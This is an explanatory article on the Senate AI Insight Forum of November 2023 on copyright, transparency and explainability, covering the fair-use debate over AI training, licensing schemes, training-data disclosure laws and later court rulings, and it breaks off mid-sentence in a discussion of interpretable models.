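# The Senate AI Insight Forum on transparency, explainability and copyright, 29 November 2023

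## What the forum was and who took part

The seventh Senate AI Insight Forum was a private meeting in Washington on 29 November 2023. Nineteen invited guests advised United States senators on copyright, intellectual property, transparency and explainability in artificial intelligence. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, ran it with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four had formed a Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which held nine forums between September and December 2023 with more than 150 experts in total, on subjects including the workforce, elections and national security.

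The official record, the appendix to a policy roadmap that the working group published in May 2024, lists a single seventh forum on 29 November and two more on 6 December. Other accounts differ on small points. *Senate AI Forum Focuses on Intellectual Property Issues*, by the law firm Steptoe, dates the forum to 30 November. *Heinrich Convenes AI Insight Forums On Transparency And Intellectual Property*, from Senator Martin Heinrich's office, counts the two halves of the afternoon as separate forums, the sixth and the seventh.

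The senators closed the forum to the press and the public, so outsiders know about it only from the guests' written statements, the senators' published remarks and interviews some guests gave afterwards.

### Why forums, and why in private

Schumer announced the series in June 2023 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. His speech set out a list of aims and a method. The aims were the SAFE Innovation Framework: security, accountability, foundations (democratic values and elections), explainability, and innovation as the "north star" for all of them. Both halves of the November meeting go back to a one-page summary of the framework. *SAFE Innovation Framework* lists copyright and intellectual property under accountability, and lists what the government and the public need to know about an AI system, its data or its content under "explain".

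The forum's format came from Schumer's objection to ordinary hearings. In *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, he argued that members at a hearing read opening statements and then ask questions for five minutes each, on different issues, and that AI would have changed before Congress acted. He wanted experts with opposing views to argue with one another around a table while legislators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and write the laws. His June list of topics put copyright in one session and "transparency, explainability & alignment" in another. By November he had merged most of these topics into one three-hour meeting because, as he told the guests in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), they were intertwined. He moved alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, to the eighth forum.

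Rounds wanted the meetings closed to avoid "grandstanding" for the cameras and to let lawmakers ask about a technology they might not know well, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, was not persuaded. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), that the Senate already had a forum for questioning executives and "it's called a hearing", where witnesses sometimes take an oath and senators can ask hard questions. Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, who agree on little, both defended the meetings as a way of gathering views.

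Warren was objecting to the first forum, where the heads of Meta, Google and Tesla took part and most senators could not ask questions. That part of her objection has less force for the seventh, which had no such guests. But the public record is just as incomplete, because readers can compare what the guests submitted but cannot see who conceded a point when challenged. By contrast, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023) is a public record of what each witness said under questioning at a subcommittee's open hearing on AI and copyright on 12 July 2023.

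The forum was scheduled from 2 to 5 p.m. Schumer opened the first half, on copyright, with a few questions and planned to hand over to Young, then Heinrich, then Rounds. The planned order for the second half, on transparency and explainability, was Schumer, Young and Heinrich, though Schumer expected the discussion to move between the topics. Few other senators came. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* on the news site Tech Policy Press, names five besides the hosts: Dick Durbin, Angus King, Amy Klobuchar, Alex Padilla and Mark Warner. More than sixty senators had attended the opening session in September (Axios, 2023).

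### Training, copying and fair use

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Each system uses a model, which is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training sets those numbers. A developer first collects works, largely by scraping, which means running software that downloads web pages automatically. In a passage that Steptoe reprinted, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory with a seat at the forum, said the most capable models need billions of items. The developer then filters the copies and cuts them into small units, such as fragments of words.

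A language model then receives the opening of a passage and predicts the next fragment. Many image models receive a picture buried in random noise and predict what is underneath. Software measures how far the prediction is from the original and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have brought it closer. After very many of these corrections, the parameters hold patterns of language or images, and the developer no longer needs the copies to run the model. Some models can still reproduce parts of their training data.

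Copyright enters at the first step. US law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, and a developer who downloads a song or an article has made a copy before any model has learned anything. Without the owner's permission, the developer needs a defence. The one that matters here is fair use, which section 107 of the Copyright Act sets out as four factors for a court to weigh:

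1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
2. the nature of the copyrighted work (courts protect a novel more strongly than a table of facts);
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part is to the whole;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Under the first factor, courts also ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning that it gives the material a new purpose or character. They weigh the factors together, case by case, so a win for one developer does not necessarily protect another. The guests' main copyright dispute was whether training passes this test.

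Schumer divided the copyright problem into two "fronts". The input front is the use of protected works to train a system. The output front is what the system then produces, whose lawful use and ownership he placed in a grey area. The division is useful because a court could excuse the copying done in training and still find that a particular output infringes. It is a poor fit for one of the afternoon's topics, the imitation of a person's voice or face, which copyright does not protect. An imitation of a singer can therefore infringe no copyright, and a draft bill called the NO FAKES Act proposed a separate right for such cases.

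The other two terms in the forum's title, transparency and explainability, are easier to confuse. Transparency means disclosing how a developer built a system, what data it was trained on, or that a text or decision came from AI. Explainability means being able to say why a system gave a particular answer. A bank could publish every record behind its lending model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model turned her down. Conversely, a hospital could use a ten-line points score that any doctor can follow while keeping the patient data behind it secret. Schumer conflated the two when he told the forum that explainability "is about transparency" and that a user should be able to know where an answer came from. Where an answer came from can mean the document that supplied it or the computation that produced it, and a developer might be able to identify the document but not the computation.

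### The guests

Music and film had six of the nineteen seats. Dennis Kooker ran the global digital business of Sony Music Entertainment, and Ziad Sultan ran personalisation at the streaming service Spotify. Beato (2023) introduced himself in *Written Statement by Rick Beato* as a producer and songwriter with 3.8 million YouTube subscribers. Ben Sheffner was a lawyer for the Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the big film studios. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland was chief negotiator for SAG-AFTRA, the union for actors, broadcasters and recording artists. Vanessa Holtgrewe came from IATSE, a union whose more than 170,000 members work behind the scenes, from stagehands to film animators.

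These six did not all want the same things from copyright, because the people who make a work often don't own it. IATSE members hold no copyright in the films they help make, but they depend on payments into their health and pension plans when the owners license those films again. As rightsholders, studios and record companies can sue or sell licences in their own names.

Three participants came from the news industry: Danielle Coffey of the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 news and magazine publishers; Curtis LeGeyt of the National Association of Broadcasters; and Jon Schleuss of the NewsGuild, a journalists' union.

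Three more came from AI developers. Ben Brooks handled public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ali Farhadi was chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI. Mike Capps was a founder of Howso, which sells AI designed to show how it reaches its results. Another three came from companies that sold tools for checking or governing AI. Mounir Ibrahim was from Truepic, which records where a photograph or video came from. Riley McCormack was from Digimarc, which makes digital watermarks. Navrina Singh had founded Credo AI, whose software helps firms oversee their AI systems.

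The last four were researchers and policy people. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, designs interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow. Andrew Trask led OpenMined, a group that writes software that lets people study data without its owner handing it over. Nicol Turner Lee directed the technology centre at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, and Zach Graves was executive director of another, the Foundation for American Innovation.

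That makes nineteen guests, and the same names appear in the roadmap's appendix, Miller's tracker and the advance list that Axios printed. Miller's running total also rises by nineteen, from 108 guests after six forums to 127 after seven. The one exception is a News/Media Alliance press release that mentioned Coffey and 19 other leaders, or twenty people, probably because someone there counted Coffey twice.

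OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic were not on the list. All five had sent people to the first forum in September, so the working group had not shut them out of the series, but none of them was present for the discussion of what developers copy and what they should disclose. Schleuss told Miller that OpenAI and other companies had scraped nearly every piece of news content from news websites, and no one from OpenAI was there to confirm or deny it.

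No organisation of book authors, illustrators or other visual artists took part, although Stability AI's best-known product makes pictures. IATSE, which represents animators, and the NewsGuild, which represents reporters, partly filled that gap. The president of the Writers Guild, which represents screenwriters, had attended in September, and a Marvel concept artist and illustrator had spoken at the July hearing, according to TheWrap's *Universal Music Exec Calls On Senate to Regulate AI*. More than seventy artists who use generative AI had also asked for a place in a letter to Schumer before the first forum, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), but none of the nineteen participants attended as their representative.

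### What the senators said

In his opening remarks, Schumer said he saw a role for Congress in promoting transparency and protecting creators. But he also warned that forcing companies to reveal "unnecessary amounts of their IP" would do harm, could stifle innovation and would help America's adversaries. In June he had given almost the same warning without the words "unnecessary amounts of", so that it applied to any forced disclosure of intellectual property. The November wording allows for some compulsory disclosure, but Schumer did not say how much is necessary. A list of the works in a training set reveals less than the model's design does. Still, a developer may regard its choice of data as a trade secret, and protecting that secret would mean withholding the information the rightsholders wanted.

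Heinrich spoke more directly about money, calling for guardrails that "fairly compensate creative work". He said that AI should be a tool for people who make things, not a replacement for them. He wanted people to know when AI is involved in what they see or in a decision about them. For high-risk uses, he also wanted a detailed understanding of how a system works and how to correct its errors. He conceded that many of the most successful recent designs are too complicated for humans to understand, and proposed work on tools to help people interpret them and on alternative designs that are easier to interpret or control from the start.

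At the end Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, drew four conclusions:

- On copyright, Congress must protect creators' ability "to maintain their identities", which "may include" making training data visible, while America stays the leader in AI.
- On intellectual property, the federal government should protect American companies' IP and see that the United States sets the international standards.
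- On transparency, Congress must build stronger disclosure requirements on top of President Biden's executive order on AI, issued a month earlier.
- On explainability, people must be able to understand why systems give the answers they do, above all in finance, health care and criminal justice, with companies taking the lead.

Schumer's four conclusions in November did not cover consent, payment or fair use, though in June he had spoken of "due credit and compensation" for people whose intellectual property others use. His conclusion on copyright was about identity, which is closer to the concern about imitated voices and faces than to the dispute over AI training.

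### The roadmap of May 2024

The working group gathered its findings from all nine forums in a 31-page roadmap. The four senators presented it as a set of areas of consensus that merited consideration, and addressed it to the committees that would have to draft any law. None of the four chaired any of those committees. The roadmap was not binding, and it was neither a bill nor a committee report.

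Nine requests to committees appear under this forum's heading, each beginning with "consider", "evaluate" or "review". The first is to consider legislation for a coherent approach to public-facing transparency, including best practice on when a business should tell people that its product uses AI. On training data, committees were to consider the policy issues around data sets that contain copyrighted or sensitive personal material, and to "evaluate whether there is a need for transparency requirements". They were also to consider incentives for makers of AI software, cameras and microphones to attach content provenance information, which records where a file came from and how it was altered, and whether people need legal protection, consistent with the First Amendment, against unauthorised use of their name, image, likeness or voice.

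On copyright law itself, the senators asked committees to review reports from the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office and to act "as deemed appropriate". The remaining requests covered the right level of automation for a given task, what federal agencies tell their own staff about new technology, executive-branch reports on provenance, and a public education campaign.

Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators backed at least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation and called for the passage of the CREATE AI Act to give researchers shared computing resources, but they named no bill and no sum under the copyright and transparency heading. Explainability, which Schumer had called perhaps the most important issue of all in June 2023, is in that heading but in none of the nine requests. In the chapter on high-impact uses, the senators encouraged committees to explore "if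 and when an explainability requirement may be necessary". That chapter also recognises the concerns of professional creators and publishers, particularly in local news, which committees "may wish to examine".

The appendix summarises the seventh forum in one paragraph. According to the senators, the guests discussed watermarking and provenance at length and told stories of creators struggling with unauthorised digital replicas. The summary records one point of agreement, that the United States will play a key role in deciding how copyright law applies to AI.

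## Whether training on copyrighted works needs permission and payment

In November 2023 no American court had decided whether fair use covers the copying done to train AI. Stability AI and the Allen Institute for AI told the senators that it does. Record companies, news organisations and unions objected to training without permission, and the film studios wanted Congress to leave the matter to judges. Several judges have since ruled. Developers have fared well in cases about training language models, but badly where they used pirated copies or built a product that competes directly with the source.

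### The developers' case

Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not the facts or ideas expressed. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Brooks based Stability AI's case on that rule. He argued that models learn "the unprotectable ideas, facts, and structures" in language or pictures, and that people can still use and enjoy the original works. He compared a model in training to a student who visits a library to learn to read. The training data contains billions of captioned images or trillions of words, so the model depends on patterns that recur across the whole set and not on any single work. He added that a "properly trained" model does not store the works, and he doubted that anyone could have built the technology without free learning of this kind.

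The library comparison leaves out two things. A student reads without making a copy, and somebody paid for the books on the shelf.

Farhadi, speaking for the Allen Institute, went further. He called training on copyrighted material fair use "at minimum" and wanted courts to examine only what a system produces, not what went into it. He argued that training data is valuable for its volume and diversity, not its creative expression, and that nobody would read a dataset of billions of filtered and converted items instead of the original book or article. He accepted that a model trained on protected works may produce infringing output. Under his rule, a copyright owner could sue over that output, but a novelist whose book was used in training and never reappeared in any output would have no claim.

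Holtgrewe (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, took the opposite view on behalf of IATSE, quoting comments that several entertainment unions had sent to the Copyright Office. The unions argued that a developer infringes copyright as soon as it copies a work, even if it never distributes anything, and that an exact copy has a weaker claim to fair use because it adds no new meaning.

### The rightsholders' case

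Coffey (2023), in *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, denied that models learn facts. She argued that they copy "expression for expression's sake", a phrase from a 2021 law review article, because a language model works on the sequence of words, which is what copyright protects in a news story. She also argued that chatbots compete with the works they copy. Courts had excused wholesale copying of web pages when the copies helped people find the originals, but a chatbot that answers in full paragraphs gives people a reason not to visit the original. Some products also fetch fresh articles when a user asks a question and summarise them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

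Her evidence came from an analysis that her own association had published the month before. Developers use Common Crawl, a very large general collection of scraped web pages, as well as smaller, curated datasets. The share of publishers' material in popular curated sets was from 5 to almost 100 times its share in Common Crawl. A developer who cared only about volume and diversity would have little reason to favour professional journalism that much, so the figure counts against Farhadi. It doesn't settle the legal point, because developers may prefer edited news for its accuracy and grammar, which copyright doesn't protect.

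The broadcasters argued mainly on economic grounds that if AI developers use stations' reporting without paying, stations will have less to spend on local news. In *Written Statement for the AI Insight Forum*, LeGeyt (2023) reported that television stations spent an average of $2.765 million each on news in 2019, more than a fifth of their budgets. He gave the example of a well-known AI system that was asked for the latest news in Parkersburg, West Virginia, and produced stories copied nearly word for word from the website of WTAP, a local station. The request for the latest news suggests that the system fetched the stories when asked, so the example is better evidence about outputs than about training. When the Senate Judiciary Committee later asked him in writing why training is not fair use, LeGeyt (2024) again answered in economic terms, saying that AI platforms take in broadcasters'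 material and create a competing product, which undermines reinvestment in news.

Sony Music put forward a narrow version of its position and a broad one. In *Statement of Dennis Kooker*, Kooker (2023) set out the principle that training a model on music is not fair use if the developer does it to create new music that competes in the music market. A page later he asked Congress to assure that copying music to train AI models is not fair use "in itself", whatever the model is for. The narrow version fits the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market, but the broad one would also require a licence for a model that only sorts songs by mood.

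### Leaving it to the judges

The Motion Picture Association (2023) rejected claims that training "is always, or is never, fair use". The Supreme Court requires a case-by-case analysis, more than a dozen lawsuits were under way, and the association saw no reason for Congress to amend the Copyright Act before judges had ruled. Its members have interests on both sides, since they own valuable films and also use AI tools to make new ones. One member, Sony Pictures, belonged to an association that was asking Congress to wait, while Sony's record company was asking Congress to rule out fair use for music.

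In *Statement of Zachary Graves*, Graves also thought that existing law could handle many of the issues. He pointed out that streaming, digitised books and search engines had all threatened to disrupt content industries, and that each conflict had more or less ended in a balance between rightsholders and consumers. The music industry's experience supports him only in part. Kooker described a "catastrophic decline" in sales of recordings before paid subscription services, which Sony had licensed, brought growth back.

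### One news article under the four factors

Suppose a local newspaper runs a 900-word report about a county hospital closing. A company downloads the page without asking, trains a chatbot on it along with billions of other pages, and sells subscriptions to the chatbot.

On the purpose of the use, the newspaper would say that the company makes money from a product that answers questions people used to bring to the paper. The company would reply that its use is transformative because the paper published the story to inform readers, while the company used it to adjust a model's parameters. The decision on this point depends largely on whether the judge considers the training run or the resulting chatbot.

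The nature of the work helps the company, because a news story is mostly fact, and nobody owns facts such as the closing date or the number of beds. The newspaper still owns its sentences and its choice of what to include. It could cite *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, in which Montgomery-Reeves (2026), a federal appeals judge, found a "creative spark" in summaries of legal points that editors try to keep to 800 characters.

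The company copied the whole article. It would answer that its customers never see the copy, and this kind of argument has worked before. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the trial judge in the Ross case, which was about a legal search engine, decided the third factor for the developer. The developer still lost overall. If the chatbot repeated whole paragraphs of the hospital story, the company could no longer argue that customers never see the copy.

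Market effect is the hardest factor to predict. The newspaper can claim that it loses readers to the chatbot, that it loses the fee the company would have paid for a licence, and that cheap machine-written local news will crowd it out. The company would say that the model would be no different without this one article, and that anyone may repeat the facts. It would also call the lost-fee argument circular, because the newspaper is owed a fee only if the use is unfair. The newspaper's best answer is that buyers for such licences already exist, since the Associated Press made a deal with OpenAI in July 2023. The trial judge in the Ross case sided with the copyright owner on this point. According to Sullivan and Seibel (2025), an effect on a potential market for AI training data was enough for him.

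### What judges and the government have said since

That trial ruling, in February 2025, was the first on fair use in AI training. The Motion Picture Association had expected rulings to begin in 2024. Federal judges in San Francisco issued two more rulings in June 2025, both about books.

In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on copyrighted books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not (Techdirt, *Judge Alsup*, 2025). His reasoning resembled Stability AI's library comparison. According to PYMNTS, he dismissed the authors' fear of competition by likening it to a complaint about "training schoolchildren to write well". Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, calls the sum a benchmark for developers who train on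 unlicensed material. That is misleading, because the sum is a poor guide to what a training licence is worth when Alsup had already ruled the training fair use and Anthropic's remaining exposure was over the pirated copies.

Judge Vince Chhabria decided Kadrey v. Meta two days after Alsup's ruling. He also ruled for the developer, but warned that training would fail the fair use test "in many circumstances" because generative AI could "flood the market" and weaken the incentive to create. Lawyers call this theory market dilution, and it doesn't require the output to copy anyone's work. A romance novelist could lose sales to thousands of machine-written romances, even if none resembled her books closely enough to infringe.

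The theory suits the music industry well. Kooker had complained to the senators that streaming services receive about 100,000 new recordings a day, many of them from generative AI tools. But he did not say what share were made with AI or estimate how much income human artists lost to them, and a court would want both figures.

Neither June ruling went far beyond its own facts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. JD Supra's *Out of the Shadow Library* (2026) adds that the rulings give no broad protection to developers who obtain works unlawfully. The Copyright Office had taken a similar position a month earlier, in an advance version of its report on AI training, which concluded that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not. The film studios had told the senators nearly the same thing. The Office also accepted a form of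 the market dilution theory, but conceded that this was "uncharted territory". *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the Houston Law Review, argues that the theory is unconstitutional where new works infringe nothing and only share a genre with the training data.

The Trump administration then took the developers' side. On 1 September 2026, in the New York litigation against OpenAI, the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) filed a Statement of Interest, which gives the government's view in a case between other parties. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler believes this was the first direct federal intervention in these cases (*US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*). The department urged the court to hold that training language models on copyrighted writing is fair use. It called Chhabria's treatment of market harm "deeply flawed" (quoted in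 IPWatchdog's *DOJ Sides with OpenAI, Warns Obstacles to AI Development Threaten National Security*, 2026).

Sag (2026) noted in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* that the department separated training from any infringing output that follows. Farhadi had proposed something close to this in 2023, and like him, the department did not rule out claims over outputs. The filing does not bind the court. It also concerns text, as Music Business Worldwide's *Donald Trump's administration just sided with OpenAI* pointed out, so its value to makers of music generators is uncertain.

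Four weeks later the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the developer Ross Intelligence, a start-up with a search engine for lawyers. Its rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, adds headnotes to court opinions, each summarising one point of law. Contractors for Ross wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from opinions labelled by how well they answered it. The contractors used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial judge found infringement of 2,243. Ross advertised its product against Westlaw, and some law firms switched. Before the Third Circuit ruled, Ross pointed the court to the Justice Department's filing, and Thomson Reuters replied that the filing did not support Ross's defence, according to Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross*.

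Montgomery-Reeves, writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross's use of the headnotes was not fair because it served a highly similar purpose and Ross hoped to compete directly with their owner. Commentators disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as a rule that training is never fair use where a licensing market exists or is emerging, but the court's own summary of its holding is based on competition and similarity of purpose. The Copyright Alliance, a rightsholders' group, takes the view stated in the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance, an authors' group, argues in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the ruling does fair use a disservice. The judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, and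 Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test the reasoning in the generative cases almost immediately.

The ruling is a particular problem for Farhadi's proposal, because Ross lost even though its search engine showed users only passages from court opinions, which anyone may copy. A judge who looked only at outputs would have found nothing to object to. The facts fit Sony's narrow claim much better, because a company that trains on recordings to sell competing music is in roughly Ross's position. Sony would still have to persuade a court that new songs serve the same purpose as the old ones, and a developer would answer that its model, unlike Ross's, creates something new.

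### Who would be paid

The creative side agreed much less on remedies than on fair use. Its members disagreed about whether a copyright owner should be able to refuse permission and who should negotiate.

| Scheme | Can the owner refuse? | Who sets the price? | Positions at the forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licensing | No | The law | Beato for; Holtgrewe against |
| Opt-out | Yes, by objecting | Nobody, unless the owner objects and then negotiates | Brooks listed opt-outs among Stability AI's own measures; Holtgrewe against |
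| Opt-in with direct licensing | Yes | Owner and developer | Crabtree-Ireland for |
| Voluntary collective licensing | Yes, by staying out | A body that bargains for its members | Coffey for; Holtgrewe wanted unions to run it for their members |

Beato argued that a compulsory scheme would pay artists fairly and give developers simpler access. It could help independent musicians most, because no developer is likely to negotiate with each of them. Owners of famous catalogues have the most to lose, since their bargaining power comes from being able to refuse. Holtgrewe objected that such schemes force owners into business with companies they didn't choose. She cited the existing schemes for musical compositions and some cable television, which critics have long accused of paying less than works are worth.

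IATSE defends copyright owners' right to refuse because its members' benefit plans receive a share of licence income through payments called residuals. If the law set a low price for AI training, studios would collect less and the plans could too. Under an opt-out rule, members would depend on the studio to object and would have no right of their own to enforce if it didn't. Crabtree-Ireland also linked owners' rights to the income of actors and recording artists, most of whom don't own the works they appear in. He wanted any use in AI systems to be consensual, opt-in and "subject to fair market direct licensing", to protect both owners and the performers who have bargained for a share.

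It is doubtful that direct licensing can work at the scale of AI training. The best evidence that it can is Sony Music's licensing record. Kooker reported close to 300 active catalogue licences, about 600 new agreements a year and roughly 200 conversations with start-ups and established companies about AI products and tools. One contract with Sony can cover an enormous catalogue, but a developer that scrapes billions of items from the web would need licences from far more owners than it could contact, most of whom have no licensing department. In 2026 the Justice Department also objected that licensing costs would favour the largest technology companies (The Next Web, 2026).

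Collective licensing is meant to close this gap by letting a small newspaper join a body that negotiates for hundreds of others. Coffey wanted such arrangements to stay voluntary and privately negotiated. She also asked the government to stop developers from tying search ranking or advertising to a publisher's consent to training. Without that protection, a newspaper that depends on a company's search engine for readers could hardly refuse that company's request for training data.

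Since the forum, rightsholders have both sued technology companies and agreed to work with them. The world's largest music companies have sued Anthropic and the music-generator companies Suno and Udio. TV Technology's *Survey* noted that News Corp and the New York Times have also sued technology companies over training. But Spotify announced plans to develop AI products with the music companies Sony, Universal, Warner, Merlin and Believe. In the announcement, which TipRanks' *Spotify to collaborate to develop responsible AI products* carried, Spotify wrote that "Copyright is essential" and distanced itself from people in the technology industry who want to abolish it.

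For most journalists, none of the four schemes guarantees any money. Schleuss (2023), in *Written Comments*, explained that employers normally own what their staff write, so a reporter has no copyright claim when her employer sells years of her work as training data, even if the resulting system later replaces her. A union can try to bargain for a share, and some NewsGuild units have won one, but employers have no duty to negotiate over it. The Associated Press would not give its unionised journalists the details of its deal with OpenAI. Schleuss therefore asked for stronger rights to bargain over the reuse of members' work and the pay for it, which concerns labour law as much as copyright.

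## What developers should disclose and whether systems must be explainable

A newspaper cannot license its work to a developer, or sue one for copying it, if it does not know the work was copied. Schleuss told Miller that journalists did not know how much had been scraped because developers do not reveal what they train on. Guests who disagreed about fair use or licensing could therefore agree that developers should keep records, but they differed on how much those records should contain and whether small developers and film studios should have to publish them.

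### Records of training data

Coffey asked for the most disclosure. She wanted a legal duty to record and disclose every unauthorized use of protected material in training, including material from websites whose terms forbid scraping. Developers would also have to disclose weighting, meaning how heavily they relied on each source. A developer can show a model some sources several times and others once, so a list of websites alone would not show the heavy use of news articles that her association had reported. She wanted the duty to cover companies that scrape, train models or adapt them for customers. She did not expect any of them to volunteer the information, because they had too much to gain by withholding it.

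Kooker called it "trivially simple" for companies that build models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters to keep records of their training data, and warned that without rules the information "will be lost forever". He is probably right about the cost of storage, since a log of file names and web addresses takes up little space compared with the files. Finding out who owns each file is much harder. One scraped page may contain an agency's photograph, a few lines of a song and a reader's comment, with no note of who owns any of them. A law that required only a log would cost developers far less than one that required them to name every owner.

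Holtgrewe, quoting the entertainment unions' joint comments, wanted dataset makers as well as model developers to "collect, retain, and disclose" records. Many developers train on datasets that others assembled, so a duty on developers alone could miss the organisation that did the copying. The unions did not want to rely on identifying marks inside the files instead of records, because anyone can strip the marks out.

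The Motion Picture Association said records would help regulators and the public judge whether a developer had acted lawfully, and that developers who expect lawsuits may have to keep them anyway. But it wanted a narrow rule that would not require a studio using an AI tool trained on its own films, or on material it has licensed, to track and disclose that material, which it said would be a burden with "no benefit". IATSE's members might disagree, since a record of which films a studio had used could help their union bargain for a share of the value.

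Brooks urged caution about any mandatory disclosure, notification, audit or licensing requirements for AI developers. He argued that such rules would fall hardest on independent researchers and small developers who share or build on open models, because they lack a company's resources. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but a weak one to exempt a company like his own, Stability AI. People had downloaded its models more than 100 million times, and Brooks cited an estimate that they produced up to 80 percent of all AI-generated images.

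### Open models and the risk of lawsuits

Brooks and Farhadi both defended open models but defined them differently. Brooks called a model open if its parameters are public, while Farhadi also required the training data, training settings, evaluations and documentation to be public. The difference matters to rightsholders because an illustrator cannot look up her drawings in a model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, but she can search the training data if the developer has published it. Brooks wrote that outsiders can "look under the hood" of an open model. With only the parameters, they can study how the model behaves but cannot look up whose work it was trained on.

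According to Farhadi, the law discourages developers from publishing this much because it offers them neither a safe harbour, which would protect companies from liability if they met certain conditions, nor a negligence standard. A developer that publishes its data can "create the appearance of a violation" when someone finds their own work there. Farhadi's argument implies that secrecy protects his competitors, though he did not say so outright. He asked for "reasonable protections for model developers" but did not give details.

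Some evidence already supported his view. The writers who sued Meta in July 2023 relied on Meta's paper about its first Llama model, which listed a collection containing pirated books among the training data. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the training data only in general terms.

Rightsholders, though, want disclosure so that they can find infringement, and a safe harbour could leave them without a legal claim even when they find it. Coffey wanted Congress to make clear that AI developers do not qualify for the older safe harbours that protect websites hosting other people's material.

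One of the sharpest critics of special treatment for open models was a lawyer at the Allen Institute when Farhadi addressed the senators. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argued that unlawful copying does not become lawful because the developer shares the results. Sharing can even make it harder to put right, since a developer cannot recall a dataset that others have downloaded. He proposed a safe harbour with four conditions:

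- the developer is a nonprofit organisation;
- its main purpose is scientific research, not product development;
- it releases its work for non-commercial use only, on terms that require others to share their versions in the same way;
- it gives access only to verified researchers.

The last condition would defeat much of Farhadi's purpose, because the Allen Institute releases datasets to the general public. It would also stop the illustrator from searching for her drawings unless she were a researcher.

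In April 2025 the Allen Institute released OLMoTrace, a tool that depends on this kind of openness. Within seconds, it finds long word-for-word matches between an answer from one of the institute's OLMo language models and the model's training data, which contains trillions of word fragments. The reader can then open the matching documents. The tool misses paraphrases, and a match does not prove that the model relied on a particular document, because the same phrase may appear in thousands of others. But users of a closed model cannot run even this check, because they cannot search its training data.

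### Disclosure laws since the forum

California and the European Union now require some disclosure, but less than Coffey asked for. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted material and whether the developer bought or licensed them. The law does not require a list of works, so a developer can comply without telling a newspaper whether it used the paper's articles. Elon Musk's company xAI sued days before the law took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets.

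The EU's AI Act requires companies that put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of the training content. The duty began in August 2025 for new models, and developers of older ones have until August 2027. Under the European Commission's template, developers list the top 10 percent of the web domains they scraped, ranked by how much content they took from each, though smaller companies can list fewer. The list would probably include a national newspaper's site but might omit a small-town weekly's. The Act exempts many open models from some technical paperwork but not from this summary, so European lawmakers accepted only part of the argument Brooks made in Washington.

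In Congress, the TRAIN Act comes closer to what the rightsholders wanted. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work obtain a subpoena for the relevant records. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that it had copied the work. The owner could get an answer without the developer having to publish its whole list, and developers would have a reason to keep the records that Kooker feared they would lose. Senator Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced the bill in November 2024 and again in July 2025, after the first version lapsed. It will lapse again if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

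### Barring black boxes from high-stakes decisions

In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, Rudin proposed that regulators forbid black-box models in high-stakes decisions "unless no equally accurate interpretable model can be constructed". A black box is a model that people cannot understand, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. The rule would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many health-care decisions, with exceptions where a person can easily check the result.

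Her case depends on her claim that a model small enough to fit on an index card can be as accurate as deep learning for predictions from tabular data, the kind found in a spreadsheet. Deep learning uses networks with many layers of calculation. Her laboratory and a group of neurologists developed one such small model, 2HELPS2B, for critically ill patients. Doctors add up points for features of a patient's brain readings and use a table to convert the total into a risk of seizures. She also described a 2018 contest on predicting loan defaults. The organisers did not think an accurate interpretable model was possible, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Researchers later built models for the same data that fitted on an index card and were as accurate as deep learning.

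Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compared it with a model that has only three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

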